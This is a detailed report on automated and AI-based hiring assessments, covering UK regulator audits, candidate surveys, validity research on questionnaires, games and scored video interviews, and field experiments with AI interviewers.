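Several providers guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, and some used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO objected that they often did this unlawfully and without candidates' knowledge, and that the guesses were too inaccurate for checking bias. Such errors tend to hide a disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 white candidates and 30 of 100 Black candidates pass, an impact ratio of 0.6. If the software assigns 30% of each group to the other at random, the group it labels white contains 70 white and 30 Black candidates, of whom 35 + 9 = 44 pass. In the group it labels Black, 21 + 15 = 36 pass. The ratio appears to be 0.82, above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

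The auditors also found tools that collected far more personal information than they needed. The worst cases were databases for finding candidates, not testing them. Companies had built these by copying millions of profiles from job sites and social media. One company promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted that period with every update, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Test vendors often need much less information, and the ICO suggested that a game might need only a name and an email address. It praised one games company for asking candidates about their demographic characteristics in an optional survey after the assessment, instead of guessing them.

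Another finding applies more to test vendors. Most providers had reused candidates' information to train or maintain their tools, and many could not show that this was compatible with their reason for collecting it.

Most of these vendors had also built a single model from all their customers' data and supplied it to every customer in the same way. In the 2019 review, 15 of 18 vendors adapted their tests to the buyer. The two samples contain different kinds of product, so the difference does not prove that vendors have moved away from custom tests.

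The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations and partly accepted the rest. The regulator's announcement, ICO (2024), states that the ICO followed up and confirmed that the companies had carried out the recommended actions. The full report makes a weaker claim, that the auditors went back to certain companies with serious outstanding problems and confirmed "work towards" the changes.

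The companies took part voluntarily, so a vendor with something to hide could have declined, and the industry as a whole may be worse than the companies audited. The ICO did not name them, so an employer cannot use the report to check a particular vendor or find out whether HireVue or Harver was audited.

### The Information Commissioner's inquiry into employers

The ICO then spoke to employers, and published *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026. *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, puts the number of employers at "over 30". *Making automated decisions during recruitment*, a summary by another law firm, Pannone Corporate, puts it at 37.

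According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers used the tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate and early-career jobs, where applicants have little experience to compare and employers hoped to measure potential. The tools included games, psychometric tests and software that scored interview transcripts. Employers used them early, before a candidate dealt with anyone in person. Some of the employers the ICO first contacted had stopped automating recruitment because they no longer needed to.

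The ICO saw no employer using AI on biometric data, for example to detect emotions in video interviews. This is consistent with SHRM's account of vendors dropping face and voice analysis. However, the ICO found software that evaluated the "language, tone and content" of speech in video interviews to predict personality. "Tone" could mean the candidate's voice or their choice of words, so some vendors may still analyze voices.

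The ICO distinguishes between software that supports a human decision and software that decides without meaningful human involvement. The most important finding is that many employers thought they were using the first kind when they were probably using the second. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator as saying that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. Simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant may work in the UK, do not count as decisions in this sense.

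The problem was clearest when employers rejected people. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements. Suppose the assessment marks 8,000 people for rejection. Reviewing each of them for just two minutes would take a recruiter 267 hours, or about seven working weeks. An employer that bought the test to save time is unlikely to do this. Its recruiters will look only at the people who passed, and may still sincerely report that a human makes every hiring decision.

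This finding casts doubt on the ISE's figures for evaluation by "people only", which rely on employers' own descriptions. The figures are most doubtful for games and questionnaires, which software normally scores, and less so for recorded interviews, which recruiters can watch themselves.

Many employers had not fully checked whether their use of the tools was fair, although a few regularly reviewed the results for bias. Most privacy notices were too vague for candidates to learn how the software used their information. Employers told the ICO that the tools had shortened hiring and improved retention. The ICO examined procedures, not outcomes, so it did not confirm those benefits or document harm to particular candidates. Like the earlier audits, the inquiry names no vendors, and a group of around 30 employers is too small to estimate how common each format is.

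### What candidates think

Candidates are sceptical of AI in hiring, but surveys show less about which formats they prefer. The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select* (2026) reports a British survey by ThriveMap, one of the questionnaire vendors in the 2019 review, and gives the result in its title. But some people might take "AI to screen and select" to mean a CV filter, and others a scored video interview. Someone who objects to both may not object to a situational judgment test that software marks with a fixed key.

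Prospects, a British careers service, surveyed 5,000 students and graduates. *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment* (Rea, 2026) describes candidates who use AI to improve their applications but object to employers assessing them with it and worry that it will hurt their chances. Employers are also ambivalent. In the 2025 ISE survey, 46% had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages, but 67% worried about bias in AI's decisions.

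Many jobseekers also suspect that software rejects them before anyone reads their application, according to a survey by the jobs site CV-Library. The ICO's findings suggest that they are sometimes right. In the CV-Library survey, reported in HRreview's *AI hiring tools ‘risk filtering out top talent’ as recruiters raise concerns*, 35% of recruiters believed they were losing top talent because AI lacks human judgment, though this is their impression rather than a measured loss.

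Disliking a test is different from refusing to take it. A graduate who needs a job may complete a game they consider absurd, while another may abandon an otherwise acceptable questionnaire because it takes 50 minutes. Experiments can compare how candidates react to different formats. To learn how many give up, however, an employer would have to count how many of the people it invites to each test finish it.

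## Validation studies: do the scores predict job performance?

Psychologists have studied for decades how well questionnaires and conventional interviews predict job performance. For automated video interviews, the most direct evidence is a HireVue study of 1,124 people at five employers. Research on games mostly compares them with other tests, so there is little evidence on whether people who score well in them perform well at work.

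### What a validity coefficient is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 sales jobs. If the company could try them all out, their annual sales would average $500,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000. Hiring the 100 people with the highest test scores raises average sales per hire by

gain = r × i × SD

Here r is the test's criterion validity and SD is the standard deviation of sales. The term i is how many standard deviations the chosen candidates' average score is above the average for all applicants. It is about 1.75 when scores follow a bell curve and the company chooses the top 10%. A test with r = 0.2 adds 0.2 × 1.75 × $100,000 = $35,000 per hire, and a test with r = 0.4 adds $70,000.

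| | Random choice | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales if the company hires the top 100 | $500,000 | $535,000 | $570,000 |
| Share of those 100 who outsell the average applicant | 50% | 64% | 77% |
| The same share if it hires the top 500 | 50% | 56% | 63% |

A test that predicts performance only weakly can still be worth buying, especially for an employer that hires a small share of its applicants. It is much less useful for judging any one person. If test scores and sales have a correlation of 0.2, about 36 of the 100 people hired would sell less than the average applicant, and many of the people rejected would have sold more than that average.

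### Questionnaires and situational judgment tests

The raw correlations in validation studies tend to be too low, partly because managers' ratings of performance are unreliable. Two managers often disagree about the same employee, and no test can predict the random part of a rating. Researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a typical reliability of 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.24 ÷ 0.77 = 0.31.

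Another problem is range restriction. If a company hires only people who score above 70 on a test, a study of its staff includes no low scorers, and the link between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers can correct for this too, if they know how much narrower the range of scores is among staff than among applicants.

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of validity research, with both corrections, that became the standard reference. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why their re-analysis a year earlier produced lower figures. The correction for range restriction came from predictive studies, which test applicants and so show how far hiring narrowed the range of scores. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning they tested current employees.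 Companies had usually hired these employees by some other method, so the range had probably narrowed very little. Applying the large correction to every study inflated the results.

| Test | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, scored by people | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgment test | – | 0.26 | 0.13 |
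| Conscientiousness questionnaire about behaviour at work | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire about behaviour in general | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The low end is the value that a test of that type should exceed in nine settings out of ten. For structured interviews, it is less than half the average, partly because some employers design and run them much better than others. A vendor that quotes only the average for its type of test therefore leaves out how widely results vary. Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for studies of the particular test in similar jobs, and suggest that cautious buyers also compare the low ends.

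Personality questionnaires predict job performance better if they ask about behaviour at work. The estimated validity rises from 0.09 to 0.23 for emotional stability and from 0.11 to 0.21 for extraversion. Publishers only have to change the wording of the questions to get this improvement.

Measures designed for a particular job also tended to do better than measures of general traits, which supports using custom tests. One of the best was empirically keyed biodata, with a validity of 0.38 and a low end of 0.26. For this measure, the publisher asks about a candidate's background and experience and awards points for answers associated with good performance. The finding does not apply to custom tests like those of pymetrics, whose models did not learn to separate good employees from weaker ones.

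The revision is controversial, especially for cognitive tests. Most of the older evidence about them comes from the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. Critics point out that its manual lists the spread of scores in each sample, and that employees' scores varied less than the whole working population's, even in concurrent studies. Employers sometimes study a test they have already used for hiring, which narrows the range of scores, and dismissals and promotions can narrow it further.

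Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correcting for range restriction wherever the necessary data exist. Responding to a critique by Oh, Le and Roth, they accept that range restriction can matter in a concurrent study, but only in unusual conditions. The test would have to correlate above 0.70 with the employer's original selection method, and the employer would need to have hired no more than a tenth of its applicants.

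In a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, the validity of cognitive tests was lower still, at 0.23. Sackett and colleagues mention the decline of manufacturing jobs and the growth of teamwork as possible reasons. Their critics suspect that the newer literature includes too many studies unfavourable to cognitive tests, and argue that modern jobs demand more learning and information processing than before. The critics have better data on the spread of scores in the old studies, but they have not shown that the newer studies are unrepresentative. The dispute matters less for personality questionnaires, because even the 1998 figure for conscientiousness was only 0.31.

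Employers can get better predictions by combining tests. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a battery of six tests: a cognitive test, biodata, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a structured interview, an integrity test and a situational judgment test. With the revised figures, the battery's validity is 0.61, or 0.56 without the cognitive test. With the older figures, leaving out the cognitive test would have lowered validity from 0.66 to 0.46. The smaller loss under the revised figures matters for adverse impact, because Black and white candidates' average scores differ by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests but by 0.23 in structured interviews.

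In the same battery, the best weights for conscientiousness and the situational judgment test are slightly negative. An employer that already has the other four scores would gain nothing by favouring candidates who do well on these two. A vendor's "fit" score may therefore include traits that predict performance on their own but add little when combined with the other scores.

### Games

HireVue's *How Game-Based Assessments Uncover Top Talent*, an e-book for employers, calls cognitive ability "the best predictor of job performance" and presents games as a way to measure it. Cognitive ability ranks fifth in the revised figures, or twelfth if the newer studies are right. HireVue's claim was widely accepted for decades, but whether it is true now depends on which side of the dispute is correct.

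Games also measure cognitive ability less exactly than conventional tests do. *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (2024), a meta-analysis, covers 52 samples totaling more than 6,100 adults. Scores from games and conventional tests correlated at 0.30 on average, or 0.45 after correction. Games designed to measure cognitive ability did no better than other games.

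These are correlations with tests, not with job performance. If a game predicts performance only through cognitive ability, its correlation with performance is its correlation with cognitive ability (0.45) times the correlation between cognitive ability and performance (0.23), or just 0.10. In the sales example, the game would add about $18,000 per hire.

Some games measure general intelligence much better than the average game does. Landers and colleagues designed a set of short games, each around particular mental abilities. Performance across the set correlated at 0.97 with general intelligence as measured by a battery of conventional tests. This estimate removes measurement error, so a single candidate's scores on the two would agree less closely. Still, it shows that a carefully designed set of games can measure almost the same thing as a conventional battery.

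Their work also included a small test of job performance, in which the game scores of 49 employees correlated at 0.29 with supervisors' ratings. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.53. Among 633 students, game scores correlated at only 0.16 with grades. Adding the conventional tests to the games improved the prediction of grades, but adding the games to the tests did not. The games and the tests had similar adverse impact, and the games' only advantage in these results was that people enjoyed them more.

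A game can also measure the wrong trait. The 2024 meta-analysis describes a game built to assess aspects of conscientiousness that turned out to predict cognitive ability better. An employer using such a game to find diligent people might mostly be selecting for cognitive ability. It could also end up with the racial gaps typical of cognitive tests without knowing it had used one.

Scores from games that measure personality agree somewhat more closely with questionnaire scores. Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso (2025) found an average correlation of 0.52 across 18 studies in *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment*, but the correlation varied widely from study to study. Some games in this field closely resemble the questionnaires they are compared with. The designers of one game turned an existing personality questionnaire into an interactive story, so some agreement was almost inevitable.

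Fadillah and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning. Supporters recommend games because candidates can misjudge themselves or lie on questionnaires, but then judge the games by how well they reproduce questionnaire results. A game that reproduced them perfectly would have the same faults as the questionnaire. The researchers call for studies that test whether games predict behaviour.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *Assessing Problem-Solving in HR Contexts* (2026), 78 people rated their own problem-solving on a questionnaire and then played a five-minute problem-solving game. Their ratings and game scores did not agree significantly. The paper concludes that the methods provide complementary information, and people's opinions of their abilities may well differ from what they can do. But the game might also measure something that has little to do with solving problems at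 work. The study didn't measure job performance, so it can't show which explanation is right. It was also too small to detect a correlation much below 0.22.

Pymetrics's models assess how closely candidates resemble chosen employees. An employer would need to know whether the candidates a model recommends do better in the job than those it does not recommend, and agreement with a conventional test would not show this.

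### Video interviews

In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues tested HireVue models that score interview transcripts. Four of the five authors work for HireVue, and the fifth is at Utah State University. They did not register their analysis plan in advance. The full set of interviews is proprietary, but the authors offer other researchers anonymised scores and performance data.

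HireVue hired 30 people, most of them with little experience of rating interviews, and trained them to use a scale with examples of weak and strong answers. The training began with an introductory session of up to two hours, followed by a session of 60 to 90 minutes for each of 15 competencies, such as problem solving or composure. On average, each person rated almost 2,500 answers from real job applicants. Each answer was rated by at least two people, and HireVue trained its models to predict the answer's average rating.

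The models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on average, below the 0.77 that HireVue gives on its website. Part of the shortfall comes from the raters, whose averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.66. Even a model that scored every answer perfectly would correlate with those ratings at only about 0.81.

The models were worse at telling competencies apart. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and communication correlated at 0.74 with the others. Communication scores correlated more strongly with the software's scores for other competencies than with human ratings of communication. A candidate who speaks clearly will therefore tend to score well on everything. Liff and colleagues point out that someone who explains themselves badly also gives a rater less evidence of other skills, and that human interviewers have similar trouble separating competencies.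 Even so, recruiters should not read much into small differences between a candidate's scores for, say, teamwork and problem solving.

The researchers compared the scores with performance data from five employers. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for maintenance workers to 0.27 for call centre staff and averaged 0.24. The table compares this average with other correlations that have not been corrected for unreliable ratings or range restriction.

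| Test | Evidence | Raw correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview, scored by people | 105 results | 0.32 |
| Games by Landers and colleagues | 49 employees | 0.29 |
| HireVue interview, scored by software | 1,124 people at five employers | 0.24 |
| Cognitive ability test | 113 studies since 2000 | 0.16 |

If the five employers' performance measures were about as unreliable as ordinary managers' ratings, correcting for that would raise the HireVue figure to about 0.31. This is respectable for a test that needs no interviewer. The main weakness of the result is that it comes from the company's own scientists and customers. The five results are consistent with each other, so a fluke is unlikely, but these employers may have used the product unusually well.

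The study found small differences between demographic groups, at most 0.20 standard deviations. But the researchers did not know the sex, race or age of the candidates in the data used to build the models, so they used software to guess these from still images. In an earlier study, the software was right about race 87% of the time. Wrong guesses tend to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, as in the Information Commissioner's audits.

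Video tools that estimate personality have weaker support. In 2022 Hickman and colleagues trained models on the words, voices and facial expressions in mock interviews. Models trained to predict the interviewees' own questionnaire answers almost completely failed on new people, with an average correlation of 0.07. Models trained on interviewers' impressions did better, at 0.37. They worked best for extraversion, where they used how much, how loudly and how fast people talked, and whether they smiled.

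A trait score from such a model describes how someone comes across more than what they are like. The scores also predicted later results poorly. Scores for conscientiousness, the trait most obviously relevant to studying, correlated with college grades at between −0.05 and 0.11.

### Would the same candidate get the same score again?

A test cannot predict performance well if a candidate's score changes when their ability hasn't. Liff and colleagues compared the scores of candidates who had taken two HireVue interviews covering the same competency and found an average correlation of 0.72. At that correlation, a candidate who scores at the 90th percentile the first time has a more than one in four chance of falling below the 70th the second time. An employer that sets its cut-off at the 70th percentile would therefore reject some strong candidates. The personality models of Hickman and colleagues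 were less consistent, with an average correlation of only about 0.50.

Some changes in score between attempts are legitimate, because a candidate may give a better example the second time. Journalists have tested the tools by changing things that should make no difference. With Retorio, they varied an applicant's clothes and background, and one reporter answered an English-language interview tool's questions in German. Drage and Mackereth chose to study Retorio and myInterview partly because of such coverage.

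Such trials prove that a product can respond to something irrelevant, but a handful of recordings can't show how often this affects real candidates. The reports may not describe the current products, because they are at least four years old and myInterview has a new owner. HireVue no longer analyses video images, so clothes and bookshelves can't affect its scores.

Transcription errors can distort scores based on transcripts. If mistakes such as "I let the audit" for "I led the audit" are more common for people with a strong accent or a speech impairment, their scores will be less accurate, and probably lower. The HireVue study's reassuring results on group differences cover sex, race and age, but not accent or speech impairment. An employer could check for this problem by having someone correct a sample of transcripts and asking the vendor to score them again.

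Accents also influence human interviewers. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which judges in the United States preferred standard American accents to international ones. A model that scores only text receives no information about how a candidate sounds if the transcript is accurate. Scoring transcripts could therefore help candidates whose speech is transcribed accurately and hurt those whose speech is not.

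### Faking and help from AI

Most validity studies test current employees, who have little reason to exaggerate because they already have the job. Applicants have more reason to, and some exaggerate more than others, which can change their ranking. Suppose that one candidate's honest answers would average 4.2 out of 5 on a diligence scale and another's 3.9. If only the second adds half a point to every answer, that candidate scores 4.4 and ranks above the more diligent one. Published validities for personality questionnaires may therefore overstate how well the questionnaires predict the job performance of applicants.

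Chatbots make it easier for candidates to exaggerate. A candidate who takes a test at home can paste in the job advertisement and ask which answers the employer would prefer. Situational judgment tests seem especially vulnerable because the scene and all the possible responses are usually in writing. The answers that experts score highest also tend to be sensible and tactful, which is what a chatbot is likely to recommend. Asking candidates to rank all five responses instead of choosing the best one would not make it much harder to use a chatbot.

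In recorded interviews, a candidate can read a prepared answer from the screen. A recruiter watching the video might notice the moving eyes and flat delivery, but a transcript-only model doesn't receive those cues. HireVue dropped facial analysis for good reasons, but this left its scoring models with less information for detecting answers written by someone else. The models in the study by Liff and colleagues probably learned from answers that people had composed themselves, since the team presented parts of the study at a conference in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared in November of that year.

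How much validity falls depends on how many candidates get help. Suppose half of them read out a chatbot's answers, and their scores are spread like everyone else's but are unrelated to their own ability. The overall correlation then falls by half, from 0.24 to 0.12. If chatbots also write better answers than most people, the loss is larger, because most of the candidates at the top of the list will have had help.

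The 2024 meta-analysis lists a lower risk of faking among the benefits researchers expect from games. Players cannot easily fake caution or boldness if they do not know which the employer wants, and a chatbot that gives advice in words is little help when a game measures reaction times. But practice improves scores in many games, so candidates who find similar ones online may do better. AI agents that can operate a browser may also learn to play for the candidate.

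An AI interviewer can ask about a detail in the candidate's last answer, which makes it harder to script the whole interview in advance. A candidate can still run a second program that listens to the questions and suggests replies. Most of the British student employers surveyed in 2025 reported unauthorised use of AI in interviews, so the older validity figures for unsupervised tests need rechecking. The simplest check is to have finalists repeat part of the test under supervision. If many of those who did well at home do badly under supervision, the employer can no longer rely on the home scores.

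### The vendors' reply: human screening is weak too

HireVue's scientists compare their product with the methods it would replace, such as a recruiter's phone call. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because an unstructured interview has an estimated validity of 0.19, while the HireVue software might reach 0.31 after a similar correction. In some settings, an unstructured interview may not predict performance at all.

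A structured interview with a trained interviewer does better, at 0.42, but few employers could give one to every applicant. Liff and colleagues calculate that a company with 25,000 applicants a year would need 12,500 hours to rate their interviews at half an hour each. That is full-time work for about six people. Such a company's realistic alternatives to the software are a quick look at each CV or a cheaper test.

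The comparison with human interviewers is still indirect, because the 0.24 and the 0.32 come from different candidates, jobs and employers. Nobody at the five companies had rated the same interviews independently, so the researchers could not tell whether people would have predicted performance better than the software did. They propose a study that would have people rate the same answers without seeing the software's scores, then compare both sets of scores with the candidates' job performance.

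## Experiments and natural experiments: what changes when an employer adopts a test

A validity study shows how closely scores track performance, but a test helps an employer only if it leads to better hires than the previous method did. To find out, researchers have to compare hiring with and without the test. They can run an experiment, in which they assign the test at random, or use a natural experiment, in which the change happened for other reasons, such as a company introducing a test at some sites before others.

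### A personality test in 1,363 shops

In 1999 and 2000 an American retail chain replaced its paper job applications with electronic ones that included a personality test. Managers still interviewed applicants in person, but they now also had a computer-scored test result. The chain's 1,363 stores switched over the course of a year, so Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, could compare people hired with and without the test at the same company.

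Median job tenure rose by 10% or more after the employer adopted the test. In a 2005 draft, Autor and Scarborough also reported slightly fewer dismissals for cause. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but introducing it had no measurable effect on minority hiring. The employer introduced the electronic application along with the test, so the application may account for part of the improvement.

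Scarborough worked for Unicru, which sold hiring tests, when the early drafts appeared. By publication, Scarborough was at Black Hills State University, according to MIT News.

### Why minority hiring did not fall

A test on which one group scores lower will reduce that group's hiring only if it makes managers think worse of the group's applicants than they already did. Suppose the test estimates reliability on a scale of 100, and majority applicants average 50 while minority applicants average 45. A manager who had formed an impression in the interview now takes the average of that impression and the test score. The effect depends on what the manager thought before:

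| Manager's average impression (majority, minority) | Gap before the test | Gap after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50 and 40 | 10 | 7.5 |

In the first row, the test gives managers the same information about the groups that they had already inferred, so the gap stays the same. Tenure can still rise because the test helps managers tell individuals apart within each group. In the second row, minority hiring would probably fall, and in the third, where managers had been too harsh, it would probably rise. The example leaves out the fact that more precise estimates also change how widely each group's applicants spread around the average, which can shift hiring a little.

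Autor and Scarborough think the first row, in which neither the managers nor the test is biased, is closest to what happened. Tenure rose about as much among minority hires as among others, which supports their view. If minority applicants had faced a tougher standard under the test than under the managers, only unusually strong ones would have been hired, and their tenure should have risen more than that of other hires.

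An impact ratio can't show how adopting a test changes minority hiring, because it leaves out how the groups fared under the old method. A test with a ratio of 0.7 might leave minority hiring unchanged if interviews had produced the same gap. The same test could reduce minority hiring at an employer where managers had rated the groups equally.

### When managers overrule the test

Managers in the retail chain could still follow their own judgment. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied what happens when managers do so at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The firms introduced a job test at different times across 131 locations, according to an early version of the paper. The data came from an anonymous company that runs online job tests (Chicago Policy Review, *Testing vs. Discretion*) and covered 300,000 hires (ERE, *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than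 You*).

People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than people hired without it. The researchers then compared managers who faced similar applicants but differed in how often they overruled the test, for instance by hiring a low scorer when a higher scorer was available. People hired by managers who overruled it more often left sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if those managers were noticing good qualities that the test missed.

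The comparison is between managers' averages, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who rarely overrules the test may have good reasons for doing so. Tenure is also only one measure of a good hire, though an important one in jobs where people spend much of a short stay in paid training. The main results concern tenure, so they neither confirm nor contradict what the retail study found about minority hiring.

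### A voice AI interviews call-centre applicants

The largest experiment on interviews took place in the Philippines between March and June 2025. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, was hiring customer service staff for large American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. A voice AI interviewed 40,103 of them, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two.

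Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. All applicants also had to take a language and analytical test to be considered for an offer. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test scores and made the hiring decision. The AI told applicants this at the start of the call. The experiment therefore tested the AI only as an interviewer.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
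|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

Offers rose by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and only 13% that they would raise it.

The retention figure counts all applicants, so it is easy to misread. Among people who started work, 82% in both groups were still there a month later. AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those people were no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, gives a 6% advantage in retention among people who accepted an offer and started. In the paper, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

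Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered more useful information. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters. The recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement. Alternatively, recruiters may have been more lenient toward applicants they had not interviewed themselves. They knew who had conducted each interview, and they gave AI-interviewed applicants slightly higher marks. Leniency alone should have brought in weaker hires, but the extra hires stayed as long as the rest. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that hired workers were no less productive.

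With AI interviews, the median time from application to first day rose from 19 days to 22. The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Whether the AI saves money depends on local wages. The researchers estimated that a human interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48 and an AI interview $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the supplier's prices. At the lowest price, an employer would need about 8,500 interviews to recover a $10,000 set-up fee. At the highest, the employer would never recover it, because each AI interview would cost more than a human one.

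PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became the firm's unpaid chief AI economist. The research received funding from a Google Cloud programme.

### AI interviews for technical jobs

In the Philippine experiment, recruiters received a recording and a transcript. Other AI interviewers also rate the candidate. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested whether such ratings improve a shortlist. Both were run at micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and grades each skill. Two of the paper's four authors work at micro1.

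The first experiment included 1,108 candidates for four kinds of technical job, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each candidate's CV and a score for how well it matched the job. Others also saw the AI's report. Both groups drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed the finalists without knowing which group had picked them. The manager passed 46% of finalists chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. Recruiters with the report picked people who had less impressive CVs but had demonstrated better skills.

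The second experiment included 34,493 applicants for a junior software job and made the AI interview part of the application for about 70% of them. In that group, 54% of finalists passed the last interview, compared with 34% under ordinary screening.

These differences are large but imprecise, because the first experiment had only 140 finalists and the second had 70. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points in the first, and anywhere from a small loss to a gain of 43 points in the second. Aka and colleagues also had no data on performance after hiring, so they could not test whether the finalists who passed the interview did the job well.

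The ratings did help check candidates' claims. In the second experiment, 21% of the candidates who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had a skill.

### AI scores and recruiters' scores on the same interviews

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared how software and professional recruiters assessed recorded interviews. The experiment involved 3,296 applicants for three kinds of technology job in the United States. The paper doesn't name the interview platform, but it is almost certainly HireVue. The platform's scoring method and the share of Fortune 100 companies that use it match HireVue's, and the researchers thank Josh Liff, who led HireVue's own validation study. An Australian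 government grant funded the research.

The platform's AI and at least one of four recruiters scored each of 1,019 completed interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn. Candidates whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the same difference in recruiters' scores.

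The abstract says that the AI predicted later success "substantially better", which slightly overstates the result for finding a new job. On that measure, the difference between the two kinds of score is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the AI's scores explain only about 2% of the variation. The AI's advantage was clearer in predicting who held a senior position, but the researchers had not registered that measure in advance. None of the measures shows how well candidates would have done the advertised job.

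Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter of candidates and 63% of the recruiters'. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority candidates made up 37% of the AI's top quarter and 30% of the recruiters'. An employer that replaced these recruiters with the AI would therefore probably have interviewed more women and more minority candidates.

### No comparable experiment on games

None of these field studies tested a game-based assessment. The closest evidence on job performance is correlational, such as the link between game scores and supervisors' ratings among 49 employees. A chain with hundreds of sites could test a game's effect by introducing it at sites in random order and comparing how long new hires stay and how well they work at sites with and without it.

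### How many candidates finish

Before any scoring, Avery and colleagues had randomly given applicants different next steps. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Another was invited to a live Zoom interview, and the rest had to record answers to five questions on their own. The invitations to record answers also said whether AI or people would score them.

| Next step | Approximate share who completed it |
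|---|---|
| Confirm interest | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview | 68% |
| Recorded audio, scored by people | 44% |
| Recorded audio, scored by AI | 42% |
| Recorded video, scored by people | 39% |
| Recorded video, scored by AI | 36% |

Recording an interview put off many more applicants than a live conversation did, even though they could record at any time. Whether AI or a human did the scoring made little difference, and the gap of about 3 points could be due to chance. Participation was about 6 points lower with video than with audio. The Zoom group had only 94 people, so its figure is the least precise.

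Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those with CV scores in the top quarter, 89% confirmed their interest, 70% completed the live interview and 40% completed a recorded one. The completion rate for recorded interviews was the same among all applicants, so the format did not selectively filter out weak candidates. At that rate, an employer using recorded interviews would lose about 60 of every 100 applicants with strong CVs before scoring anyone.

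Women and men were equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. The AI's higher scores for women can help only those who complete it.

To find out why people gave up, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. The two groups expected about the same effort, but those invited to a recorded interview rated the process less fair (6.6 out of 10, against 7.8). They also thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, against 21% for a live interview, so the invitation seemed a weaker sign that they would get the job. An employer might therefore lose fewer people if it invited fewer applicants and told them how few it had invited.

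Only 25% of applicants invited to micro1's AI interview in the second experiment completed it, an even lower rate than for the recorded interviews. The AI interview took longer and came at the very start of the application, so the two rates don't show which format people dislike more. The experiments provide no completion rates for questionnaires or games.

### What candidates say and what they do

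Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each system had a random mix of features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system. The table shows these estimates.

| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
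|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 29 |
| A human makes the decision, instead of AI alone | 27 |
| Rejected applicants can ask for a human review | 16 |
| Applicants can choose human evaluation from the start | 13 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 13 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 7 |

People valued a human review about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. If they wanted a review only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. They may also see a review as a sign of respect, although the question didn't include how often one would succeed.

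The job seekers were nearly as happy with AI screening applicants first and a human choosing among those who passed as they were with AI only making suggestions. Under the first arrangement, however, a human may never see a rejected person's application. An employer could win approval by offering this kind of "human involvement" without giving rejected people the human review they probably had in mind.

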